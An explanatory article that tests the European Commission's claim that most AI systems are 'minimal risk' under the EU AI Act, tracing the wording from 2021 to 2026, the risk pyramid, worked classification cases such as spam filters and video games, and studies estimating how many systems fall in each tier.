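# The European Commission's claim that most AI systems are "minimal risk" under the AI Act

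## What the Commission said, and where "minimal risk" sits in the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it has been in force since 1 August 2024. On the day of the proposal, the Commission said that the vast majority of AI systems, including spam filters and video games, pose "minimal risk" and that the new law does not regulate them. The Commission has repeated this claim ever since, and it bears directly on the dispute over whether Europe regulates AI too heavily.

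### The AI Act in brief

Article 1 of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) says the law aims to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI in a single European market and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights from AI's harmful effects. The Act covers only software that meets the definition of an "AI system" in Article 3(1), which is roughly a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Commission's guidelines, reposted on a law blog in *Text of EU Commission Guidelines* (Backer, 2025), explain that the Act does not cover software that only executes rules people wrote out in full.

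Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in the course of its work. *New rules for Artificial Intelligence*, published by the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York (EACCNY), reproduces a questions-and-answers page that the Commission issued with the proposal. The page gives the example of a CV-screening tool, where the developer is the provider and a bank that buys the tool is the deployer. Companies outside Europe have the same duties if their systems reach the EU market or affect people in the EU. The Act does not cover private, non-professional use.

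The Commission sorts AI systems into four risk levels and draws them as a pyramid, with the highest risk at the top. The table follows the Commission's AI Act page as it stood in September 2026. Its dates reflect *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "AI Omnibus", which amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its high-risk rules.

| Layer | What the Act does | Example | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
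| Unacceptable risk | Bans the practice | Social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| High risk | Sets strict requirements before sale | CV-sorting software for recruitment | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
| Transparency risk | Requires disclosure | Chatbots | August 2026 |
| Minimal or no risk | Sets no rules, according to the Commission | Spam filters | – |

One ban came later than the others: the prohibition of "nudification" apps, which the Omnibus added, applies only from December 2026.

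An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is that it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to check, as with many medical devices. The second is that its use appears in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. The classification depends largely on the provider's intended purpose, so the same text-classifying software can be minimal risk when a company sells it to sort junk mail and high-risk when the company sells it to sort job applications.

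### The wording from 2021 to 2026

The European Commission first made the claim in *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), its press release of 21 April, where it wrote that the proposal "allows the free use" of applications such as spam filters and video games that use AI. It put the vast majority of AI systems in this group and added that the draft "does not intervene here". Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, was more careful the same day in *Speech by Executive Vice-President Vestager at the press conference*. She placed "the great majority of AI applications" at the base of the risk pyramid, giving spam filters and a factory system that reduces waste as examples. She said these could be used freely only in the sense that the proposal would add no restrictions to existing consumer law. The press release did not include this qualification.

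The questions-and-answers page differed again, in two ways. First, in the text that EACCNY preserved, the Commission wrote that people could develop and use all other AI systems "subject to the existing legislation without additional legal obligations". This is narrower than "free use", which suggests that there are no restrictions, because it describes only what the new law adds to existing law. Second, the press release referred to "AI systems" without limit, whereas the questions-and-answers page referred to AI systems "currently used in the EU". Someone could in principle check the latter claim by taking an inventory at a given date. But a claim about systems in use in April 2021 does not cover later ones such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

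The Commission made the boldest version of the claim in December 2023, when Parliament and Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, reached political agreement on the Act. *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) replaced the earlier example of video games with recommender systems, which pick the next film or product to show someone. The Commission wrote that these and spam filters would enjoy a "free-pass and absence of obligations", and it no longer mentioned existing law.

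The claim survived in the Commission's updated questions and answers, which Flanders' innovation agency, VLAIO, republished as *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Commission kept its 2021 wording but extended the claim to systems "currently used or likely to be used in the EU", which made it partly a forecast. The same page also makes recommender systems seem an odd example of minimal risk. It says the recommender systems of very large online platforms are not on the high-risk list because other EU laws, including the Digital Services Act, already cover them. Leaving them off the list to avoid regulating them twice is not evidence that they are harmless.

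When the Act entered into force in August 2024, the Commission softened its wording. In the text that EUbusiness carried, "most AI systems" replaced "the vast majority", and these systems faced "no obligations under the AI Act". The words "under the AI Act" make the statement much easier to defend than a plain "absence of obligations", because data protection, consumer and product safety law can still impose obligations. The text still gave recommender systems as an example.

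After making the claim in press material, the Commission included a version of it in its February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system. In paragraph 63, reproduced by Backer, it wrote that the vast majority of systems "will not be subject to any regulatory requirements under the AI Act". The paragraph gives no examples and does not use the label "minimal risk". It is also unclear which systems the Commission was counting, because its phrase "systems, even if they qualify as AI systems" could be read to include ordinary software that the Act does not cover. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

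In September 2026, the European Commission's AI Act page had mostly returned to its 2021 wording. The Commission wrote that the Act "does not introduce rules for AI that is deemed minimal or no risk". It again listed video games as an example, no longer mentioned recommender systems, and again applied its claim that most AI systems are minimal risk to those "currently used in the EU". The Commission gave no figure or date for that claim on the page, though the AI in use in the EU had changed a good deal in five years.

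Several weaker statements are easy to mistake for this one. Higher on the same page, the Commission writes that most AI systems pose "limited to no risk", which also covers systems with transparency obligations. Orssich (2021), a Commission official, titled a slide "Most AI systems will not be high-risk". In *Risk levels*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, classes the vast majority of applications as harmless, includes customer service chatbots among them, and describes them all as subject to "no or minimal rules such as transparency obligations". Each of these statements could be true even if the minimal-risk claim were false. If a large share of new systems were chatbots and image generators, most AI would still avoid the high-risk rules, but much of it would be subject to disclosure requirements.

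### Minimal risk as a remainder

The AI Act itself contains no "minimal risk" category. The legal scholar Gasiola went through the Act level by level in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025) and found no mention of a minimal-risk level and no criteria for belonging to one. Recital 26, the passage of the preamble that sets out the risk-based approach, refers only to unacceptable practices, high-risk systems and transparency obligations for certain systems. The closest provision is Article 95, which encourages voluntary codes of conduct for a group of systems it defines by exclusion, as AI systems "other than high-risk AI systems".

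A system is therefore classed as "minimal risk" by elimination. The provider of a spam filter, for example, has to ask whether the filter is an AI system, whether Article 5 prohibits what it does, whether it belongs to a regulated product that needs outside checks, whether Annex III lists its use, and whether Article 50 requires a disclosure. The filter is "minimal risk" if the answer to the first question is yes and the answers to the other four are no. This process doesn't require anyone to assess how often the filter discards genuine messages or how much that harms the people who miss them.

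Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but the label "minimal risk" doesn't depend on measuring either. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that "combination" can be read in more than one way. Suppose one fault occurs once in a hundred uses and does 1 unit of harm, while another occurs once in a million uses and does 10,000 units. If probability is multiplied by severity, the two are equal, at 0.01 units per use. If severity comes first, as Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies, the second fault is far worse. They also found no specific method for calculating risk in the Commission's documents, from its 2021 impact assessment (the staff study of the proposal's likely effects) to its recent guidelines.

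In its 2021 questions and answers, the Commission named the criteria behind the high-risk list: how widely people use an application and for what purpose, how many people it could affect, how far they depend on the outcome, whether the harm is reversible, and how well existing law already deals with it. A use's absence from the list is therefore some evidence that the drafters considered it less dangerous, but weak evidence about any particular system. According to Gasiola, a system that poses significant risks in practice but matches none of the listed criteria stays in the lowest risk tier, because the Act has no procedure for reassessing it individually. He calls this a significant loophole. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only if it finds that they pose at least as great a risk as the uses already there.

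Gasiola and colleagues offer a more sympathetic reading, in which lawmakers accepted the risks of systems in the bottom layer and left them alone because the burden of regulating them would outweigh the benefit. That seems a fair account of the policy. It also means that the same "minimal risk" label can apply to a system because it can do little harm, because another law already covers it, because regulating it would not be worth the burden, or because nobody thought of it when the list was written.

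### The pyramid and its German forerunner

The Commission's risk pyramid dates from the same time as the claim. Vestager described it in her speech, and Liboreiro's *'The higher the risk, the stricter the rule'* (2021), a Euronews report on the proposal, reproduced the Commission's graphic. The names of the layers have changed slightly since. The second from the bottom was first called "limited risk" and is now "transparency risk", and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Pyramid of risks* (2021) called the lowest one "low or minimal risk".

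The idea probably came from Germany. In October 2019 the German Data Ethics Commission (2019), an expert body asked to develop rules for data and algorithms, published a "criticality pyramid" of five levels. It covered all algorithmic systems, not only AI. Level 1 was for applications with "zero or negligible potential for harm", which needed no special measures. Measures for higher levels could include transparency duties or a published risk assessment at Level 2, approval before launch at Level 3, and constant supervision through a live interface at Level 4. Level 5 applications would be fully or partially banned.

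The claim that most systems are minimal risk also has a precedent in the German body's work. *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (Wendehorst, 2021), a talk by the body's co-chair, summarised its position as being that most algorithmic systems need no regulation. Gasiola notes that the Commission never credits the Germans directly. However, its impact assessment mentions their five-level system, and the supporting study it commissioned reproduces their pyramid in full, so the influence is likely, though not certain.

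The two pyramids define their lowest level differently. The Data Ethics Commission wanted lawmakers to write one scheme for assessing every algorithmic system, based on the likelihood and severity of harm, that would also consider the people and setting around the software. Level 1 would have covered systems with little potential for harm, whereas the AI Act's lowest level consists of systems the Act does not mention. Wendehorst warned in 2021 that the pyramids' similar shape and colours should not distract from "very important differences", and counted the Act's sector-by-sector approach among them.

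A pyramid also suggests how many systems are in each layer. *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024), a guide from the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble, argues that the Commission intended this. According to the guide, the German drawing ranked systems by criticality alone, while the Commission probably used a wide green base to reassure people who feared overregulation. Vestager's phrase about the great majority "at the large bottom" supports that reading. But the width of a layer is a designer's choice, and the version on Orssich's slide has no numbers.

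A system can belong to more than one layer, and Orssich noted on the slide in June 2021 that the layers are "not mutually exclusive". A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for example, is high-risk and must also disclose that it is a machine. Gasiola concludes that transparency is not a risk level, since the Article 50 duties apply whatever a system's risk classification. The Commission's scheme places a chatbot that books train tickets one layer above the bottom. On Gasiola's reading, it belongs at the bottom but still has a legal duty, so "minimal risk" does not mean "no obligations".

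He also finds that the pyramid lacks a layer for systems that are not high-risk but still carry duties. A provider whose system falls under Annex III can avoid the high-risk requirements by concluding that the system poses no significant risk, but under the 2024 text the provider still had to document that assessment and register the system.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have no layer on the pyramid either. The Commission did not anticipate them in its 2021 proposal, and lawmakers later gave them a separate chapter with duties on matters such as transparency and copyright, plus further duties for models that could pose "systemic risk". The Bundesnetzagentur states that the four levels apply only to AI systems. *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* added a systemic-risk tier below high risk, but had to make it small because probably only two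 models, GPT-4 and Gemini, were above the computing threshold at the time. The Commission has kept four layers and describes the models separately. A company can therefore build a spam filter on a large language model and sell it as a minimal-risk system, while the Commission's AI Office supervises the model's provider under rules that the pyramid does not show.

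## Whether "minimal risk" means no obligations: spam filters, video games and harder cases

"Minimal risk" covers the systems left over after a series of earlier questions, so we can test the label by applying those questions to actual products. The table lists them in order, with dates from the final text of the AI Omnibus (the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

| Question | If the answer is yes | Applies from | Systems already on the market |
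|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it an AI system (Article 3(1))? | The Act applies, including a duty to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | No exception |
| 2. Does Article 5 prohibit the practice? | Nobody may sell or use the system for it | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for intimate imagery without consent and child sexual abuse material | No exception |
| 3a. Does Annex III list the use (Article 6(2))? | High-risk requirements, unless Article 6(3) exempts the system | 2 December 2027 | Free of the requirements until their design changes significantly |
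| 3b. Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside check (Article 6(1))? | High-risk requirements | 2 August 2028 | Free of the requirements until their design changes significantly |
| 4. Does Article 50 require disclosure? | Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Content generators sold earlier had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |

The grace period for older high-risk systems covers every copy of a type and model whose first copy was lawfully on the market before the deadline. A company that sells the first copy of a CV-sorting program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

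Because the layers overlap, answering yes to the third question does not settle the fourth. The main guidance on the fourth is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July. The official guidance on the third is still provisional. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

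### A spam filter, and the same software in a recruitment office

The simplest spam filters block a message if its sender or a word in it is on a hand-typed list. Such a filter is probably not an AI system, so the Act would not cover it and it would not be "minimal risk" either. But the boundary is hard to draw precisely. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, on its AI Act help desk, includes expert systems among the techniques that count as AI, although they learn nothing from data and reason from rules and facts that specialists have encoded. A filter that weighs dozens of hand-written clues against each other might or might not count as AI.

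A spam filter that learns from messages users have marked as junk is an AI system, but Article 5 doesn't prohibit what it does and Annex III doesn't list it. The European Commission says that spam filters don't "interact" with people in the sense of Article 50(1), because they only collect one-off feedback, and that the signals they send to other software need no marking as AI output under Article 50(2). The Commission is therefore right that the Act imposes no system-specific duties for spam filters, its favourite example. But a vendor can take on such a duty by adding a feature that writes users a summary of the mail the filter has caught, because the Commission includes AI-written summaries among the outputs that providers must mark in machine-readable form.

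If the vendor sells the same text classifier to rank job applications, the classifier is high-risk, because Annex III lists that use. The European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" at this step. The system remains high-risk even if a recruiter reviews every ranking, because human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. The vendor also can't avoid the classification by splitting the ranking between several modules that look harmless on their own, because the Commission treats them as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

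An employer that buys a spam filter and uses it to screen job applications becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. Under the amended Act, the original vendor must then give the employer technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The Omnibus also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. A sentence in the licence is enough to avoid the duty, but a vendor who believes that minimal risk means no obligations has no reason to include one.

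### Listed uses that escape the high-risk rules

Some systems fall under Annex III and still avoid the high-risk requirements. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already finished;
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
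- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The text classifier can meet the first condition. If an employer uses it only to send each application to the department that advertised the post, its task is narrow and procedural. The Act's preamble gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example of such a task. If the classifier marks some applicants as promising, it influences who gets an interview, and the exemption does not apply. The exemption also does not apply to any system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating their personal data to judge things such as reliability or performance at work. The European Commission adds that a preparatory function must be separable from the high-risk system it serves. If it structures or feeds the output that influences an individual case, it is also classified as high-risk.

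The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document that assessment, which authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database. The European Union kept both duties in the Omnibus but shortened the registration form. Providers no longer have to name the countries where they sell the system or summarise their reasons, so anyone who consults the database will see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but not why. The duty to document starts on 2 December 2027, along with the rest of the classification rules for listed uses.

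Gasiola found no layer in the pyramid for this group. The program that routes job applications is "minimal to no risk" and free of obligations under the definition on the European Commission's help desk, but the Act places a small burden on its provider, who must keep a file and fill in a form.

### Video games

Much of what video game players call AI may not count as AI under the Act. Many computer-controlled opponents follow scripts or search through possible moves, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system place a chess program that searches with a fixed scoring rule outside the Act.

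A video game opponent trained by machine learning is an AI system, and Article 50(1) is harder to apply to it than to a spam filter. The article requires providers to make sure that people know they are interacting with AI. The European Commission reads "interaction" to include an exchange of actions as well as words, which seems to cover an opponent that reacts to the player's moves. The duty does not apply where the AI is obvious. The Commission gives the example of characters in a single-player game, provided that no other person could be taking part and that the AI is obvious to every user, including vulnerable ones. An online game that fills empty places with trained bots under human-looking names meets neither condition, so its provider has to tell players that they are facing bots.

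Characters that converse through a large language model make the same issue harder to settle. A talking innkeeper in a single-player fantasy game probably falls under the exception. But the Commission wants to limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and it rules out virtual-reality settings with realistic avatars or voices that children, older people or people with disabilities may not easily tell from humans. Where the exception doesn't apply, one clear notice before the first conversation is usually enough. The Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where players may grow attached to a character or where many of them are children.

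Article 50(2) separately requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect its origin. A studio that uses someone else's image generator to design scenery is a deployer, so the generator's provider is responsible for the marking. If the studio builds a generator into the game and offers it under its own name, the studio can become the provider. The European Commission treats ordinary rendered frames as outside the rule. It also allows content that the game generates in real time and never stores to go unmarked if marking isn't technically feasible and players know that AI made it.

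Deployers have a further duty to disclose deep fakes, meaning AI-made images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would pass as authentic. A convincing copy of a real football commentator's voice could be a deep fake, but a generated dragon is not. The Commission also counts people and places that don't exist but plausibly could, which brings a good deal of realistic game art closer to meeting the definition. If a work is evidently fictional, the Act requires only a disclosure that does not spoil it.

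Since 2 December 2026, a game with an image generator has also had to comply with a new ban in Article 5 on systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not intended for that purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. It could apply to a character editor that turns players' photographs into realistic figures.

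A game can also move into a higher risk category if it uses a camera to infer whether a player is bored or frightened, for example to adjust the difficulty. Software that infers emotions from biometric data, such as an image of a face, is high-risk wherever Article 5 does not ban it. The company running the game must already tell players about this feature, and the European Commission suggests a pop-up before the game starts. The high-risk requirements apply from December 2027. If a school used the same game in class, this feature would be prohibited, because the Commission notes that the Act bans emotion inference in education and at work except for medical or safety reasons. Software that infers boredom from how often a player loses does not seem to use biometric data, so it would fall outside these rules.

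Reward schemes are the hardest case to classify in advance. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A system that learns when each child is about to stop playing and times a prize to prevent it could meet that description. Whether it does depends on how much harm results, which can't be determined from the software alone. If a game's reward scheme falls just short of the threshold, it is minimal risk and has no specific duties under the Act, because Annex III doesn't list reward schemes as high-risk.

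### Recommender systems

The AI Act usually imposes no specific duties for systems that choose the next song or video. The European Commission places recommender systems outside Article 50(1) because in principle they do not interact directly with users, and outside Article 50(2) as long as they only select or rank existing content. A recommender system can still be high-risk because of its purpose. For example, Annex III includes the placing of targeted job advertisements, which can cover a system that decides who sees which vacancy.

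In June 2023, Parliament voted to add to the high-risk list the systems that very large social media platforms use to recommend user-generated content, but the final Act leaves them off the list.

A video platform's recommender system can be minimal risk under the AI Act and still be regulated by the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services. That law requires online platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use to rank content. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public debate, and submit to audits. The Omnibus now makes the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor under the AI Act for AI systems built into these very large platforms, and the European Union describes the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits as the "first point of entry" for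 examining those systems.

### Maintenance and shift planning

Software that predicts from a bearing's sound when it will wear out usually carries no specific duties when used in a factory. The European Commission lists predictive maintenance among the systems outside Article 50(1). The software's written reports also need no marking if they are strictly technical and intended only for a limited group of staff.

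To be high-risk, the software would have to be a safety component, a term the European Union narrowed in the Omnibus. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency, convenience or quality control no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Even if the software in a factory machine is a safety component, most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a different part of Annex I. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

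On a wind turbine, the same software is judged against a different list, Annex III, which covers safety components in the supply of electricity. Software that only schedules service visits optimises performance and isn't covered, but software that stops the rotor before a damaged part breaks off has a safety function and can be high-risk from 2 December 2027. Classification is harder when an operator buys the software to save money and then relies on it in place of routine inspections. A missed fault could then injure someone, which points towards high-risk however the software is marketed. A worn bearing in a factory press could also injure someone, so the difference in treatment comes more from the lists than from the danger.

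Whether shift-planning software falls under Annex III depends on the kind of data it uses. A program that forecasts how many customers will visit a shop on Saturday, and therefore how many cashiers it needs, evaluates no employee and falls outside the list. Annex III does cover systems that allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", such as a planner that gives the busiest shifts to the fastest cashiers or keeps people with frequent absences off weekends. Many products are harder to classify. Software that matches shifts to contracts and stated availability uses information about individuals, but arguably not about their behaviour or traits. Combining products can also change the classification. If a vendor feeds its customer forecast into a module that picks named employees, authorities would probably assess the two together under the European Commission's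 draft approach to linked systems.

### Duties that reach every AI system

One obligation in the AI Act applies whatever the risk level. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 has required providers and deployers to address their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The original version, as the European Commission explained it, required them to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy. This duty applied to an office using a machine-learning spam filter as well as to a hospital using a diagnostic system.

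In November 2025 the Commission proposed to remove the general AI literacy duty from companies and have itself and the member states promote AI literacy instead. Parliament and the Council did not go that far. Under the version in force since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies, and described the old Article 4 as an obligation on "all providers and deployers of AI systems". The new wording applies just as broadly, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's AI Act page. That page includes AI literacy obligations in its timeline but also states that the Act does not introduce rules for minimal-risk AI.

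How much the duty matters depends partly on who enforces it. The original Act set no EU-wide fine for breaching Article 4 and left penalties to national law. The Omnibus changed this for systems that the AI Office supervises, which include many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, the Office can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for infringing any applicable provision. As worded, that covers Article 4, even for a spam filter. For most firms, a short staff briefing would probably be enough to meet the duty.

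Open-source AI systems are the only group for which "no obligations" may be literally true. The Act does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are prohibited, high-risk or covered by Article 50. A machine-learning spam filter released under such a licence seems to be exempt even from the AI literacy duty.

The codes of conduct under Article 95 are voluntary. Companies that sign up apply some of the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk.

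Minimal-risk systems can still have obligations under other EU laws. A spam filter that reads people's mail processes personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation applies to it. Consumer law prohibits misleading descriptions of a product, and the European Commission points out that sellers may have to disclose an AI function before purchase even when users can obviously tell they are interacting with AI. The single-player game that falls outside Article 50 may therefore still need to mention its AI on its sales page. General product safety law also covers consumer products whose AI is not high-risk.

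The Omnibus also gave the providers and deployers of these systems permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. To explain why systems outside the high-risk group need this, the European Union gave the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, whose biases can restrict people's rights or shut certain groups out of public services.

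## How many AI systems are minimal risk

The European Commission first estimated the share of AI systems that would be high-risk in order to calculate the cost of compliance. Section 6.1.3 of its 2021 impact assessment used an upper estimate of €65 billion for AI investment in the EU in 2025. It put the cost of compliance at 4% to 5% of that, or about €3 billion if every system had to comply. But only high-risk systems would have to, and the Commission acknowledged that lawmakers had "not yet decided the list of high-risk applications". Since it meant the high-risk rules for exceptional circumstances, it supposed that "no more than 5% to 15%" of applications would fall under them, which reduced the estimated cost to between €100 million and €500 million.

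The Commission based this range on an assumption about which systems lawmakers would classify as high-risk, not on a count of systems. Later in the same section, it used firmer wording, writing that 5% to 15% of applications "are estimated to constitute a high risk", but added no new evidence.

The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) assumes that high-risk systems make up 10% of AI systems and of AI investment, but states that "the actual proportion is unknown". It also predicts that the law itself will change the share, because some interviewees said they might avoid building regulated systems to save the extra cost.

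The Commission's impact assessment reproduces a 2020 survey of AI use by the polling firm Ipsos, covering 9,640 companies in 30 European countries. The most common uses were optimising processes or equipment and detecting anomalies, at 13% of companies each, followed by automating processes at 12%. This fits the idea that most AI is ordinary business software, but Ipsos asked about techniques rather than the purposes that largely determine a system's risk class.

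The group of systems that the percentages describe has also changed. In 2021 the Commission noted that most AI systems were still rule-based, and some of these fall outside the final Act's definition of an AI system. Excluding them could raise or lower the minimal-risk share. Many were probably harmless, but *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites earlier warnings that rule-based programs that score people or decide who is eligible for a service could also be excluded.

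### From 15% to 85%

On its AI Act help desk, the European Commission describes the prohibited, high-risk and transparency layers, then writes of the bottom layer that "all other AI systems remain unregulated". It adds that, when it prepared the proposal, "it was estimated that these would be 85%". This sentence was already on the page in October 2025 and had not changed by August 2026.

The Commission doesn't explain the figure, but it is almost certainly 100% minus the 15% at the top of the 2021 range. If so, it includes systems that aren't minimal risk. The 15% covered only high-risk systems, so the other 85% still includes the chatbots and image generators that have transparency duties, which the Commission lists among the regulated systems in the same help desk answer. If, say, 20% of all systems had only transparency duties, the minimal-risk share would be 65%.

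The subtraction also uses only the upper end of the range, 15%. At the lower end, 5% of systems would be high-risk and 95% would not. The 2021 estimate therefore shows only that the Commission expected at least 85% of AI applications to fall outside the high-risk rules, not how many it expected to be minimal risk.

### What researchers found when they classified systems

Four studies have applied the Act or its drafts to a list of systems. Two date from March 2023, when the law was still under negotiation, and are now mainly of historical interest. *AI Act* (2023), by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, covers systems for company functions such as purchasing and human resources. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) classifies German AI products and projects listed on the online platform Lernende Systeme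 ("learning systems").

In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions*, Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024) had a language model generate uses of AI in phones and wearable devices, then classified those uses. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), which covers German AI start-ups, is the newest and largest of the four counts and the only one to use the Act as adopted.

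| Sample | Legal text | Low or minimal risk | Transparency duties | High-risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 company systems (2023) | Drafts of 2021 and 2022 | 42% | Not counted separately | 18% | 40% |
| German AI products and projects (2023) | Draft of April 2021 | About 70% | – | About 30% "regulated" | – |
| 138 machine-generated mobile uses (2024) | Draft with amendments | 41% | Not counted separately | 58% | – |
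| 628 German start-ups, each graded by its riskiest use (2026) | Act as adopted in 2024 | 48.3% | 26.3% | 25.4% | 69 firms, left out of the percentages |

The sample of company systems and the machine-generated one also contained one possibly prohibited use each.

Of the four, Hauer and colleagues come closest to the Commission's claim, but they warned that their list was not representative and that they often could not tell whether a provision applied to a given system. Incomplete entries on the platform may be part of the reason. Peljto and colleagues audited it and a second German platform in 2026 and found gaps in the information on both, particularly about training data and risk assessments.

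The 42% of systems that appliedAI classed as low-risk is a minimum. If all 42 unclear systems turned out to be low-risk, the share would be 81%. appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk class when in doubt, but its discussions with the European institutions suggested that most unclear cases could end up as low-risk. appliedAI also counted chatbots as low-risk if the only requirement was to disclose that they were machines, so neither figure is the share of minimal-risk systems.

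The overall percentages depend just as much on which examples appliedAI chose. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk and none was clearly low-risk, while 13 of the 14 systems in marketing and sales were low-risk. appliedAI included between eight and 14 examples for each company function, a mix that has little to do with how often companies use each kind. It took the examples from public sources to illustrate what AI can do, and left out most AI specific to one product or industry.

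This problem is worse in the 2024 study. Constantinides and colleagues asked GPT-4 for three uses in each of 46 domains, from a list they built starting with the eight high-risk areas in Annex III. Law enforcement therefore got as many entries as any everyday domain. They judged that 128 of the 138 uses already existed, but the study doesn't report how common each one is. They also interpreted the law broadly. For example, they classed a child-tracking wristband for parents as high-risk because it may affect vulnerable people. That reason came from draft amendments and doesn't make a system high-risk under the final Act. Their 58% figure reflects how easily someone can think of high-risk uses for a phone, and is very weak evidence of how common such uses are on the phones people own.

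### The 2026 count of German start-ups

The appliedAI Institute for Europe used a language model with web search to collect 2,451 uses of AI from the start-ups' websites and product material. Five language models classified each use by majority vote, with ties going to the lower risk class. Two people then reviewed the results and changed the classifications they thought were wrong.

The models graded 197 of the 559 classified firms (35%) as high-risk, and human reviewers reduced this to 142. The reviewers moved 49 firms from high-risk to low-risk and raised none to high-risk. The institute reports that its tool was 89.6% accurate, but this is a weak test because the reviewers started from the tool's answers. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake in the 2024 study by Constantinides and colleagues, where all its errors were high-risk uses it had called low-risk. Language models evidently don't err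 in a consistent direction on this task, so a count that relies on them needs careful checking.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's high-risk share is probably too large under current law, for two reasons. The institute ignored the Article 6(3) exemption for listed uses that pose no significant risk, because the Commission had not yet issued guidance on it. It also finished before the AI Omnibus was final and expected the amendments to change only the deadlines. But the Omnibus also eased the rules for safety components and machinery, so some firms graded high-risk under product law may now belong in a lower risk category.

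The sample is also unusual. A company had to be less than ten years old or have switched to AI within that time, and AI had to be a significant part of its business. Companies applied or were nominated by investors and technology firms. Of the 369 firms that the institute could assign to an industry, 66 were in health and social care, where AI in medical devices is often high-risk. An established software company that adds a sales forecast to its accounting program would not appear in the sample, nor would a factory that builds its own quality-control system. Much of Europe's minimal-risk AI is probably of this kind.

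Generative AI lowers the minimal-risk share considerably. Among 111 start-ups building on it in a 2024 list, the appliedAI Institute for Europe graded 27.9% as low-risk, 59.5% as having transparency duties and 12.6% as high-risk. Among the other 448 firms, 53% were low-risk. Generative AI firms made up a fifth of the 2024 list and nearly a third of the start-ups in the institute's 2025 survey. If both groups kept the same risk profile, that change alone would reduce the overall low-risk share from 48% to about 45%. Transparency duties, which the Commission could reasonably treat as a small special case in April 2021, may now be the most common outcome among newer AI companies.

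### Two illustrations: unclear firms and riskiest uses

The institute could not classify 69 of the 628 firms. One, for example, offered a news-monitoring agent, but its website didn't make clear whether the agent wrote text, which would bring transparency duties, or only selected articles. The low-risk share would be 43% (270 of 628) if all 69 firms belonged in the higher layers and 54% (339 of 628) if all were low-risk, so low-risk firms would not be a vast majority in either case.

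This range doesn't account for firms the institute may have misclassified. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how practitioners classify AI systems under the Act, calls applying the rules "far from straightforward" and says earlier research had not tested how people without legal training do it.

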